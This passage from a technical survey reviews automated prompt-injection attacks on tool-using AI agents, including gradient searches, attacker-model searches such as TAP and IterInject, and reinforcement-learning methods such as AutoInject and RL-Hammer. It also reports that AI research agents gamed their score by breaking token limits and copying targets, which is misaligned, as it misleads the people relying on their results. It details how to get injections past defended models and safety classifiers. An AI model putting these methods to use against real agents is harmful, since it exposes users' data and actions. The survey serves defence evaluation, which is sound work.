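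Researchers came to trust PGD partly because its runs ended at nearly the same loss wherever they started. GCG also has an explicit objective and a repeatable procedure, but its runs on agents are much less consistent. In the gradient version, a quarter of attempts succeeded, yet half the pairs had at least one success in four attempts. Some of that spread comes from variation in the agent's own behavior. Hofer and colleagues suggest using computing time for more restarts instead of longer runs, which is sensible because the outcome depends on where the search starts.

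One ablation is not enough reason to give up on gradients. It covered only two of the four domains, Slack, which was the easiest to attack, and Workspace, which was the hardest. The model it attacked, Qwen3-4B, is small and had no defence. Training a model to resist injections might remove most of the weaknesses that random sampling finds and leave only rare ones, and a gradient could then matter again. The ablation also used the original GCG, and newer gradient methods reach much lower losses.

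### What the variants add

Some variants make the optimised text reusable. Neural Exec, which Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso published in 2024, searches for an "execution trigger", text that wraps any instruction the attacker chooses and makes a model carry it out. The universal attack by Hofer and colleagues has a similar form. Liu and colleagues optimised a single separator to go between a document and the injected instruction. It worked in 71% of email cases and 87% of code cases. Those rates are 10 and 5 points below GCG run afresh on each document, a small loss for an attacker who wants to use the text many times.

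Another idea is to change the loss. AttnGCG uses white-box access to a model's attention weights to add a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the reply to the adversarial tokens. The reasoning is that the model can't follow text it hardly attends to. On random targets, Panfilov and colleagues measured an average loss of 3.76 for AttnGCG and 4.43 for plain GCG. After they tuned the settings of both, GCG had the lower loss, at 3.26 against 3.68, so AttnGCG's earlier advantage may have come from better default settings. This is weak evidence about injections, where drawing attention to the attacker's text could help in ways that random targets don't reveal. Pandya and others used attention in this way against models that developers had trained to resist injections.

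Strings from GCG tend to run together scraps of code and several languages, so a filter for improbable text can catch them. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) replaces the gradient shortlist with suggestions from a diffusion model, which produces text by gradually refining noise. The resulting jailbreaks are readable, and the paper reports the highest success rates among the methods it compared. If the same holds for injections, a filter for improbable text would stop only attacks from the older kind of search.

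All of these need information that providers of closed models usually withhold. Labunets and others got around this with a side signal, a number that a provider returns for some other purpose and that roughly follows the loss. A search can rank its candidates by this number. The ablation with random proposals makes this route look more serious, because GCG's success seems to have come from ranking candidates by loss.

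Other variants average the gradient over several steps, so that a single misleading gradient has less effect. ADC (adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimisation) lets each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens during the search. Gradients can adjust a mixture smoothly, much as PGD adjusts a pixel, and ADC gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. There are now more than 30 such methods, and choosing and tuning them by hand takes a lot of work.

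### An AI agent that designs attack algorithms

Panfilov and colleagues gave that job to an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with access to a computing cluster, the code of the published attacks and their results. In each round the agent read the earlier results, wrote a new search algorithm, ran it and used the outcome to plan the next one. The algorithms, rather than the agent itself, generated the injections, and they needed white-box access to the model under attack.

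The score was the average loss on a set of training targets, with a fixed amount of computation and a fixed number of adversarial tokens. In the main run, each target was a sequence of ten random tokens, and the attack controlled 15 tokens. Panfilov and colleagues chose random targets so that an algorithm could score well only by searching well, not by using the target's meaning. The agent worked on three open models in turn, moving to the next when progress stalled.

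For comparison, they tuned 25 of the published methods with Optuna, a standard program for finding good settings, giving it 100 trials for each. The agent passed the best of these by its sixth experiment. The table gives the average loss on targets that the agent had not seen, where lower is better:

| Model under attack | RAILS (no gradients) | GCG | GCG, tuned | I-GCG, tuned (best published) | Agent's version 82 |
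|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.71 | 7.62 | 5.32 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 11.11 | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 17.37 | 5.04 | 3.55 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.34 | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.52 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 13.01 | 4.43 | 3.26 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

The agent's algorithm is the best on average, but its gains are uneven across models. It did worse than plain GCG on Llama-2-7B, even though that was one of the three models the agent had worked on. Most of its improvement over the tuned I-GCG comes from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the agent had never used Llama-3-8B.

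Panfilov and colleagues then tried the algorithms on prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a Llama model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted input. The agent's best algorithms succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned method from the literature. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the agent's algorithm succeeded 84% of the time.

This goal was much easier than taking over an agent, because the attack only had to make the model output a single fixed word, with no tools to call or arguments to get right. In the printed examples, the injected text already asked for that word in plain English. The attack also passed tokens straight to the model without checking that they would survive conversion to text, so some of the successful strings might fail in a real document. Hofer and colleagues had to get tool calls and arguments right using strings that survived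 conversion, so the 100% and their 24.1% can't be compared.

In a separate experiment, the agent worked directly against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It practised on one harmful query, and Panfilov and colleagues tested the resulting algorithms on 40 others. The best algorithm from the second of two runs got 80% of these past the model, compared with 48% for the best published method. (For the first run, the paper gives both 75% and 40%.) The published methods reached a lower loss than the agent's algorithms on the practice query but a higher loss on the new ones. A search that reaches a very low loss on one query may therefore be fitting that query too closely.

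The agent's algorithms contained little that was new. Version 82 combines ADC with a way of rescaling gradients from another paper, and most of the agent's other attempts changed only the settings. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, independently arrived at the same combination with different settings. The library of earlier attacks was essential. When Claude started with GCG alone, its best loss on the training targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. Claude's most original contributions were ways to escape when a search got stuck, such as changing a few tokens at random and starting again from there. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that their set-up limited the agent by making it run a complete attack to test each idea.

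The agents also found ways to lower the score without improving the attack. Late in the first safeguard run, Claude began using more adversarial tokens than the rules allowed, searching for lucky random seeds, and starting each run from the previous run's answer. These tricks lowered the training loss but did not help on held-out queries. GPT-5.5 found that 15 controllable tokens leave enough room to copy in the ten target tokens at the start. Panfilov and colleagues excluded that version and told the agent to stop.

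They argue that no one should believe a new defence until it has survived this kind of automated research. Each run needs only five GPUs and a subscription costing $200 or less, so designers of defences have little excuse for skipping it when the weights are available. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. The safeguard experiment is a partial counterexample, since the agent fitted its algorithm to that model. The SecAlign result is instead evidence of a strong general search, because the agent developed those algorithms on unrelated models and never worked against the defence.

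To run the same loop against a tool-using agent, researchers would need a score that tracks the tool call more closely than a sentence's probability does. They would also have to protect that score from manipulation by the AI doing the research.

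## Search in plain text by a language model

An attacker who sees only an agent's replies can't run GCG, but can have a language model write an injection in ordinary English, read the agent's reply, and write a better one.

### The loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most attacks on language models as a loop of four steps: propose, score, select and update. In the calendar example, an attacker model proposes several texts for the event's description. The attacker tries each one on the assistant, and a scoring procedure gives each response a number. The attacker keeps the highest-scoring texts, and the attacker model revises them using their scores and the assistant's responses. Suppose the assistant ignores one text and just lists the guests, but after reading another it mentions an email it may have to send. Both texts have failed, but the second is a better one to revise.

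GCG follows the same loop, with token swaps as proposals and the loss as the score. It changes one token per step, while a language model can replace the whole pretext at once. The model's text also stays fluent, so a filter for improbable text is unlikely to flag it.

The hard part is scoring candidate attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that a search amounts to random guessing if its only feedback is whether AgentDojo counts an attack as successful, and they didn't find token probabilities useful either. The methods below differ a good deal in what they use instead.

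### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) was originally a jailbreak method. In an older method, PAIR, an attacker model repeatedly revises a prompt. TAP runs several lines of revision in parallel and drops the weakest. Hofer and colleagues adapted TAP to agents, with GPT-5 as the attacker, GPT-5-mini as the judge, and the agent's own model as the target.

In the single-task version, the attacker model receives the attacker's goal and the agent's conversation up to the point where the injection will appear. After each attempt, it also receives the judge's score and the agent's full response and any tool calls. Each branch keeps its own history of attempts.

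The search starts from three roots, and the language model writes three candidates for each, nine in total. The agent runs with each candidate in place, the judge scores the responses, and the best eight stay. Each of those gets three revisions, making 24, and again the best eight stay. The tree can grow five levels deep, so a full search tries roughly 100 candidates, compared with 204,800 for GCG. The search stops early if a candidate's score passes a threshold. The original TAP also discarded off-topic candidates before trying them, but Hofer and colleagues dropped this step because it didn't help with injections.

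The universal version has the same form as universal GCG, except that the attacker model writes the passages around the goal and the search ranks them by their mean score over the training pairs.

The table compares the attack success rates with GCG's. The GCG injections in the GPT-5 column come from open-weight models because GCG can't run on GPT-5.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 | Hours per run |
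|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | under 1% | 1.5 |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1% | 21.9 |
| TAP, single-task | 44.6% | 4.5% | 0.6 |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% | 2.4 |

TAP did about twice as well as GCG on Qwen3-4B in less than half the time, although this time comparison leaves out the price of calls to GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. TAP's lead varied by domain. Single-task TAP succeeded in about 67% of Slack trials, but universal GCG matched or beat it in Workspace, the hardest domain.

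On GPT-5, universal TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs and single-task TAP on about 14%. Their overall success rates look the same because the universal injections were less reliable on the tasks where they worked.

### The judge

The judge evaluates only the agent's first response to an injection. Against Qwen3-4B its precision was 52.3%, meaning that 52.3% of the injections it marked as successful actually worked. In many of the false positives, the agent appeared to comply at first but then failed to carry out the task. The judge's recall was 100%, so it never marked a working injection as a failure.

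The perfect recall is weak evidence that the judge can recognise successful injections, since a judge that approved everything would also have perfect recall. Together with the judge's overall accuracy of 53.1%, these figures imply that it counted about 98% of the injections as successes. The stopping rule probably contributes to this, since a search that ends when the judge counts an injection as a success will mostly deliver injections that the judge approves. Against GPT-5 the judge's accuracy was much higher, at 85.9%, mainly because most injections failed and it recognised them as failures. Only 29.4% of the injections it counted as successes actually succeeded.

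A false success does more damage than a wasted query because it can end the search before better candidates are tried. Hofer and colleagues expect that a better calibrated judge would make the attack substantially stronger. Scoring the agent's whole run might improve calibration, though every attempt would then take longer.

Another possible problem is that the search kept revising injections that only led GPT-5 to ask clarifying questions. GPT-5 often responded this way instead of doing what the attacker wanted, and the judge's instructions allow a middling score for an agent that hesitates or asks for clarification. Hofer and colleagues don't test whether the search did this.

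### The attacker model

Hofer and colleagues repeated every TAP experiment with GPT-5-mini in place of GPT-5 as the attacker and changed nothing else:

| Target and version | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, single-task | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, universal | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5, single-task | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5, universal | 0.4% | 4.7% |

GPT-5, the stronger attacker, did moderately better than GPT-5-mini when it could tailor the text to one task. It helped far more with universal injections, where the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B rose more than fourfold. Hofer and colleagues think GPT-5-mini converged on narrow ideas that suited individual tasks, while GPT-5 found pretexts that made sense in many situations.

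The table's results may reflect the attacker models' willingness to write injections as well as their skill. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and writing a prompt injection looks like one. The attacker model sometimes returned nothing usable, a polite refusal in place of the injection, or an injection that warned the agent not to trust it. In one configuration, nearly half of the searches with GPT-5-mini ended with an empty injection or a refusal. GPT-5 refused less often.

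Testing a defence with TAP can make it look stronger than it is if the attacker model is weak. A developer who used GPT-5-mini to write universal injections against GPT-5 would have measured an ASR of 0.4% and might have concluded that the agent was practically immune. With a better attacker model, the same search succeeded at least once on almost a third of the task pairs.

### Evolutionary search

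TAP discards a candidate once it drops out of the best eight. Nasr and colleagues used a search that keeps weaker candidates if they differ enough from the rest. They took the design from AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the improvements. They built on OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

A controller stores past injections in a grid whose cells correspond to ranges of length and diversity. Each cell keeps only its best injection, so short injections don't compete with long ones. This scheme is called MAP-Elites. The controller also divides the injections into separate populations, or islands. In each round it picks some of the best injections and some random ones, and passes them to Gemini 2.5 Pro with their scores and the agent's responses. Gemini writes eight new candidates. A critic model then scores each one from 1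 to 10 based on what the agent did with it.

Nasr and colleagues ran this search on 80 AgentDojo cases from Slack, Travel and Workspace, with up to 800 queries per case. These are the results for models with no added defence:

| Target | AgentDojo's fixed template | Evolutionary search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
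| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The search percentages count a case as broken if any attempt succeeds. TAP's 45% can't be compared with them because it is a much stricter measure, an average over repeated trials of the injections TAP finally chose. The fixed template's 0% against GPT-5 Mini is more informative, because a developer who relied on that template would have reported no successful attacks on a model that the search broke in three out of four cases.

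The search tried eight candidates a round and needed a median of 13 or 14 queries against Gemini and Llama, so it typically succeeded in its second round. The grid and the islands can't have contributed much by then. Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler evolutionary algorithm with a single store of candidates. The more elaborate one worked better in a few settings, but they doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much. They noticed no wholly new strategy among the injections, which relied on encodings, other languages and disguises that people had already described.

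### IterInject

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses rules instead of a judge to classify each attempt, because a judge that reads intent into a response can be wrong. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's own check determines whether an attack succeeded, which removes the false successes that occurred with TAP. A failed attempt is "partial" if the agent did some of what the attacker wanted, "detected" if its response contains words typical of a refusal, and "ignored" otherwise. A success scores 3 points, and the three kinds of failure score 2, 1 and 0 in that order. A language model called the optimiser receives the outcome, an explanation of it and the full history of attempts, then writes the next version of the attack.

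The order of the two lowest outcomes is debatable. An agent that notices an injection and refuses it has at least read it as an instruction, but it may be harder to persuade than one that overlooked the injection. Chen and colleagues don't test whether detected attempts lead to success more often than ignored ones.

IterInject also uses results from earlier goals when it attacks new ones. It starts from a bank of seeds, which are general disguises for an instruction, and keeps a running score for each. After every goal, it adds the seed's average points per attempt to that score. An ignored attempt earns 0 points, a partial one 2 and a successful one 3, so a seed with one of each gains (0 + 2 + 3) / 3, or about 1.7, while a seed that succeeds on its first attempt gains 3. The attack therefore tries seeds that work quickly first on the next goal. After each batch of seeds, a model writes a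 new seed based on the batch's failures. A fixed rule determines the approach, such as combining the pieces that came closest to working, or switching to another format if the agent kept detecting the old one.

On 510 AgentDojo cases, the benchmark's fixed prompts had an overall attack success rate of 32.9% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 11.6% on GLM-5.1. IterInject raised these rates to 47.8% and 17.5%, using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, as the optimiser. AgentVigil, an earlier search that applies generic edits such as shortening or rephrasing, reached 39.2% and 18.2% on the same two models. Chen and colleagues rebuilt AgentVigil from its description because its code isn't public.

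Most of IterInject's successes on AgentDojo needed no refinement. Across four target models it succeeded 633 times, and in 443 of these the starting prompt already worked. Refinement succeeded in another 190 cases, about 12% of those where the starting prompt had failed.

The gains were much larger on InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, where the fixed prompts succeeded in under 4% of cases. IterInject reached between 33% and 90%, depending on the target model. Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method there, with Qwen3.5-27B as the target. The "theft" column counts cases in which the agent both retrieved private data and sent it to the attacker:

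| Version | Harmful action | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0% | 6.3% |
| Revision only | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| Seeds only | 24.2% | 18.8% |
| Seeds and revision | 66.7% | 34.4% |
| Seeds, revision and full history | 69.2% | 60.2% |

Chen and colleagues stress that combining seeds with revision improves results by more than the sum of their separate gains. But the combined version can also revise several seeds in turn, so it probably gets more attempts, and the table doesn't show how many successes come from the extra attempts alone. The last row is more informative because it changes only what the optimiser can read. Access to the full history made little difference to single harmful actions but raised successful thefts from 44 to 77 out of 128. Theft takes two steps, and the history shows the optimiser which step earlier versions achieved. These are single runs, so small differences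 in the table mean little.

Chen and colleagues also attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model MiniMax-M2.1. Their attack achieved five of nine goals, compared with one for a bare instruction. It achieved all three goals that involved leaking information but did not fully achieve any of the three that involved lasting changes to files. The agent approved every tool call automatically, so there was no person who might have stopped the attack. The attack also made many attempts, using 39 seeds for each goal and trying each seed up to ten times. Of the 351 combinations of seed and goal, 46 succeeded.

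### AdapTools

An attacker can learn more from a refusal if they can read the model's reasoning. In *AdapTools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined why Qwen3-8B rejected existing injections. Its written reasoning often described the injected request as a security risk or a distraction, and sometimes noted that the requested tool was unrelated to the user's task.

AdapTools uses these explanations as feedback. It picks a tool the attacker wants the agent to call, looks up a suitable strategy in a library, and has a language model write an injection based on it. If the agent calls the tool, AdapTools adds the strategy to the library. If not, another model reads the agent's reasoning, works out why the agent refused, and revises the strategy, for up to five rounds. The library starts empty. When it grows too large and its strategies become too specific, AdapTools groups similar strategies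 and merges them into a more general one, provided the success rate doesn't fall by more than a set amount.

The other change is to the attacker's goal. If the user is ordering coffee, a request to transfer money fits the situation better than a request to delete a file. AdapTools estimates which tool the agent would normally call next from counts of past behaviour:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{\text{count}(f_i \to f_j)}{\sum_k \text{count}(f_i \to f_k)}$$

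Here $M_{ij}$ is the share of times that tool $f_j$ followed tool $f_i$ in ordinary runs. Suppose that after a product search, the agent made a payment in 60 of 100 runs, searched again in 30 and sent an email in 10. The payment tool has the highest share, 0.6, so AdapTools chooses the attack tool whose description is most similar to the payment tool's. This requires the attacker to know which tool the agent has just called, as someone who runs one of the agent's outside services would.

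Wang and colleagues compared AdapTools with AutoHijacker, an earlier method that also uses a language model to optimise injections. They had to rebuild AutoHijacker themselves. They tested both methods on their own collection of 3,691 agent runs and 277 attack tools. On GPT-4.1, the attack success rate was 26.1% for AdapTools and 12.0% for AutoHijacker. On Qwen3-8B, the rates were 60.6% and 29.6%. The difference was smaller on InjecAgent, where AdapTools scored 3.6 percentage points higher on GPT-4.1 and 6.5 points higher on Qwen3-8B.

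Choosing a fitting tool accounted for 4.7 points on GPT-4.1 and 7.9 on Qwen3-8B. It's odd to count this as a better injection, since the attacker succeeded partly by asking for something easier. This helps an attacker who will take any profitable opening, but not one who needs a particular file deleted. It also makes the attack success rate (ASR) hard to compare with results on AgentDojo, which fixes the attacker's goals.

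### Search or repeated guessing

These methods could simply be automated trial and error. They would differ from it if they met two of the four criteria for a principled attack, having an explicit objective and a search that improves with a larger budget.

All of these attacks have a goal that can be written down. Chen and colleagues write theirs as

$$\max_{p} \Pr\left[a \in \{a_1, \ldots, a_T\} \mid o_t = p\right]$$

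where $p$ is the injection, $o_t$ is the tool result that contains it, $a$ is the action the attacker wants, and $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the agent's actions during the run. This is a better objective than GCG's, because it counts the email as sent whatever the agent says beforehand and whichever step it happens at. AdapTools has a narrower version that counts only the agent's next tool call.

However, none of the searches computes this probability. TAP and the evolutionary search are guided by a model's rating of the agent's response, and IterInject uses points that its designers assigned by hand. GCG also maximises a proxy for success, but it computes that proxy exactly from the target model, whereas a judge's score is another model's estimate. The plain-text searches half meet the criterion, because their objective is explicit but only loosely linked to the score, and in TAP's case the link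 is known to be poor.

More attempts help, but only up to a point. Wang and colleagues report that the ASR rose from about 35% after one round to over 80%, levelling off at about five rounds. They measured this while building the strategy library, not on new cases. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries, but their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

This plateau is less informative than PGD's, which was similar from every starting point. Nasr and colleagues saw high variance between runs of their search and expect several independent runs to succeed more often than one, so the plateau may only mean that one run has stopped finding new approaches.

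Some of the improvement would also come from retries without feedback. Against Qwen3-4B, TAP often succeeded with its first or second candidate, before there was anything to revise. Hofer and colleagues compared TAP with a bare instruction and with the same instruction surrounded by random characters. They did not compare it with a hundred injections written by GPT-5 without seeing any results, which would show how much the tree contributes. The best evidence so far that feedback matters is IterInject's result on theft, where access to the full history raised the success rate by 26 points.

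These attacks are more than blind guessing, at least when the goal takes several steps. On easy targets, much of their strength seems to come from the attacker model's existing ability to persuade other models, and PGD has no equivalent. With the same TAP code and settings, the universal success rate on Qwen3-4B can be 10.7% or 45.2%, depending on which OpenAI model writes the injections. A TAP result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attacker model, and a defence that withstands today's attacker model needs to be retested when a better one appears.

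## Training a model to write injections

TAP and IterInject show the attacker model its failures but keep its weights fixed, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) updates them. In RL, a model called the policy writes an injection, software runs the agent on it, and the attack receives a score, called the reward, for how well it worked. Training then makes the policy more likely to write injections like those that earned high rewards.

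### Sparse reward and GRPO

In the calendar example, the policy receives the attacker's goal $g$ (send the greeting) and the context $c$ (the question about guests), and writes the text $x$ for the event. The simplest reward $r(x)$ is 1 if the agent sends the right email and 0 if it doesn't. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, c)}\left[ r(x) \right]$$

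The average of this reward is the share of the policy's injections that work. Training therefore maximises the attack success rate itself, whereas GCG and TAP maximise a stand-in for it. The attacker also needs no gradients from the agent, because only the policy's weights change.

The attacks below all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and others published in 2024 for training models on mathematics. The policy writes a group of candidates for the same case, and GRPO compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

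$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

$A_i$ is the candidate's advantage. The update makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. GRPO limits how far a single update can shift these probabilities and usually adds a penalty for drifting from the original model.

If the policy writes four texts and the agent ignores them all, every reward is 0. The mean is also 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the four runs. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) This problem, known as sparse reward, occurs most of the time against a strong target. If each text has an independent 1% chance of working, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a success.

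### AutoInject's comparison score

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, present AutoInject, which gives failed candidates different rewards. It remembers the best text found so far and asks another model, usually GPT-4o-mini, whether each new candidate is more likely to succeed. The feedback model reasons in writing and then answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. AutoInject uses the probability the model gives to "1" as the comparison score, $r_{\text{pref}}$, and adds it to two results from AgentDojo's checks:

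$$R = 0.7\,r_{\text{sec}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{util}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{pref}}$$

Here $r_{\text{sec}}$ is 1 if the agent carried out the injection task, and $r_{\text{util}}$ is 1 if it completed the user's task. The weight $\gamma$ is 0.8 for the first tenth of the query budget, then falls in steps until it reaches 0.1 at the halfway point and stays there.

Suppose four candidates all fail at the injection task and also disrupt the user's task. Only the comparison scores differ, and their mean is 0.5:

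| Candidate | Comparison score | Difference from mean | Difference squared | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.09 | −1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.01 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 1.6 |

The squared differences average 0.065, so the standard deviation is about 0.255. Dividing each difference by this standard deviation gives the advantages. The policy now learns to write more text like D, although D also failed. The value of $\gamma$ doesn't affect the advantages here because it multiplies the differences and the standard deviation equally.

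It does matter once some candidates succeed. If neither injection preserves the user's task, a successful one with a comparison score of 0 receives a reward of 0.7 early in the search, while a failed one with a score of 1 receives 0.8. AutoInject can therefore rank a failed injection above a successful one until $\gamma$ falls.

The comparison score also doesn't reflect how the agent reacted, because the feedback model receives the two tasks and the two texts but not the agent's response, which TAP's judge does receive. When every injection in a group fails, the policy therefore learns only what GPT-4o-mini predicts will work. The feedback model's instructions favour sophisticated patterns such as encoding, which may not suit the target.

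### AutoInject's results

The policy is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, much smaller than GPT-5, which Hofer and colleagues used as an attacker. It writes up to 30 tokens, which AutoInject places after a fixed handwritten template. Training starts afresh for each pair of user and injection tasks. It runs the agent up to 260 times, in groups of eight, and stops early if a candidate achieves both tasks. All 260 runs take about 1.5 hours on a single Nvidia Titan RTX, a desktop graphics card.

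Chen, Zhang and Tramèr tested AutoInject on the full AgentDojo benchmark, which now has 949 pairs. They also built a random search with the same scoring and budget, which keeps the best text so far and replaces 30% of its tokens at random. The table gives attack success rates:

| Target | Best template | Random search | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | 34.0% | 39.6% |
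| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.5% |

AutoInject had the highest rate on every model, but random search accounts for over 80% of its gain over the best template on Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. The learned policy mattered more on GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper reports the same random search rate, 34.04%, for both Gemini models, so one of those figures may be an error. AutoInject also had some success against the defended model Meta-SecAlign-70B.

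AutoInject's reported 12.6% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against 5.7% for the best template, is harder to trust. Both figures supposedly come from the 144 Banking pairs, but the template rates match whole numbers of successes only out of 949, not 144. The comparison is probably between AutoInject on Banking alone and the templates on all four domains. Banking is also easier to attack, at least on GPT-5-nano, where AutoInject succeeded in 36.6% of Banking cases.

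It is also unclear how much the learned suffix adds to the template, because the paper gives two different templates. In the main text, the template is a bare instruction, which on its own works in 0.5% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the appendix, it is a message impersonating the user, which works in 23.6% of cases, the highest rate of any template in the table.

### Many tries against one

In the comparison with templates, AutoInject gets up to 260 tries on each pair. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr don't state how many tries each template had, but it was probably one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, every template's success rate corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 949, which would rarely happen if the rates were averages over several runs.

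Repeating a template 260 times would narrow the gap by an unknown amount. If each try of the best template had an independent 1.6% chance of breaking any given GPT-5-nano pair, 260 tries would break about 98% of the pairs. AutoInject broke only 11.5%, so most pairs seem to resist almost every try, and the template's few successes probably come mostly from easy pairs.

A better control comes from an ablation on the Banking tasks. In the last row, the same small model writes candidates without any training or comparison scores, and the attack keeps whichever did best on the agent:

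| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| No comparison score | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| No training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Repeated sampling accounts for nearly all of the success on GPT-4.1-nano, but on GPT-5-nano the full method roughly doubles what repeated sampling achieves. The comparison score adds 11.6 points on GPT-5-nano when the policy is being trained and only 2 when it isn't, which fits the idea that the score helps mainly by giving GRPO a training signal when successes are rare.

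Selection also affects the utility figures. GPT-5-nano completed 80.4% of user tasks with no attack but 90.2% under AutoInject, and GPT-4.1-nano rose from 39.2% to 60.4%. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr attribute this to the reward, which trains the policy to write injections that leave the user's task intact. That could explain why utility doesn't fall under attack, but it's a weak explanation for why it rises.

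Their counting rule is a simpler explanation. A pair counts towards utility if any successful injection also left the user's task complete. If no injection succeeded, the pair counts if the agent still completed the user's task. The no-attack figures, such as 78 out of 97 for GPT-5-nano, appear to come from one run per user task. An agent that completes a task in 40% of runs has a 98% chance of completing it at least once in eight runs.

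The effect doesn't require training, either. Random search reached 94.0% utility on GPT-5-nano and 61.0% on GPT-4.1-nano, slightly above AutoInject on both. Training may still have protected the user's task on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where utility was 41.8% under AutoInject and 19.7% under random search, but both are below the 48.5% reached without an attack. Separating the two effects would require running each final injection several times and running the agent without an attack the same number of times.

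AutoInject's lead over other searches also depends on the attacker model. On the 80 pairs used by Hofer and colleagues, AutoInject succeeded in 42.5% of cases on Qwen3-4B. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr compare this with 36.6% for TAP, which is TAP's rate with its weaker attacker model, GPT-5-mini. With GPT-5, TAP did slightly better than AutoInject. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr also rebuilt the evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues with AutoInject's small model and a budget of 260, and hid the agent's text from it because a third party would seldom see that text. The rebuilt search nearly matched AutoInject on Qwen3-4B, at 40.0%, but reached only 13.9% on GPT-5-nano's Banking tasks. Training therefore seems to help a weak attacker model on a hard target. The experiment does not show whether AutoInject would beat the original search, which had a stronger model and a larger budget.

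An outside attacker would also struggle to obtain the utility reward, since they can't tell from the greeting's arrival whether the user got the guest list. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr consider this reward realistic for a developer testing its own agent or an attacker practising on a copy. The method can also run without it.

### RL-Hammer

AutoInject has to train again for every pair, but a policy trained on many pairs can write an injection for a new one immediately. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025), from the University of Maryland and Meta, introduces RL-Hammer, which takes this approach.

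RL-Hammer handles sparse reward by training against an easier model as well as the real target. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reran it with success on the target weighted three times as heavily as success on a weaker Llama model, or 0.75 to 0.25 if succeeding against both scores 1. If one of four candidates succeeds against the weaker model and none succeeds against the target, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.25. The advantages are then about −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 1.7, so the policy still gets a training signal.

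However, a lone success on the target would produce the same advantages as one on the weaker model, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The 3:1 weighting only matters when a group contains successes on both models. Until then, training fully reinforces injections that work on the weaker model, which may be useless against the target. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) suspect that this mismatch limits RL-Hammer against strong defences.

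Chen, Zhang and Tramèr object that RL-Hammer requires the attacker to put a weaker model into the target's environment, but attackers rarely have access to the target system. An attacker who can simulate that environment could presumably run any open model in it, so the number of practice runs may be the greater obstacle. The rerun in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* used 310 training cases from InjecAgent, with eight candidates per case and 20 passes through the data, for a total of about 50,000 injections. The training ran on five A100 GPUs.

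RL-Hammer gets high success rates on simple agent tasks. When Yin and colleagues ran it on InjecAgent, a single attempt succeeded in 94% of cases against GPT-4o-mini and 86% against GPT-5-nano. Plain GRPO, without the weaker model, reached 46% and 11%. InjecAgent tests only one decision by the agent, so these figures don't show how often RL-Hammer would succeed on AgentDojo's longer tasks.

### PISmith

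PISmith, by Yin and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University, changes GRPO itself to address two ways it fails when successes are rare. It doesn't use a weaker target or a comparison score. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the attacker needs only the target's replies and a way to tell whether the attack worked.

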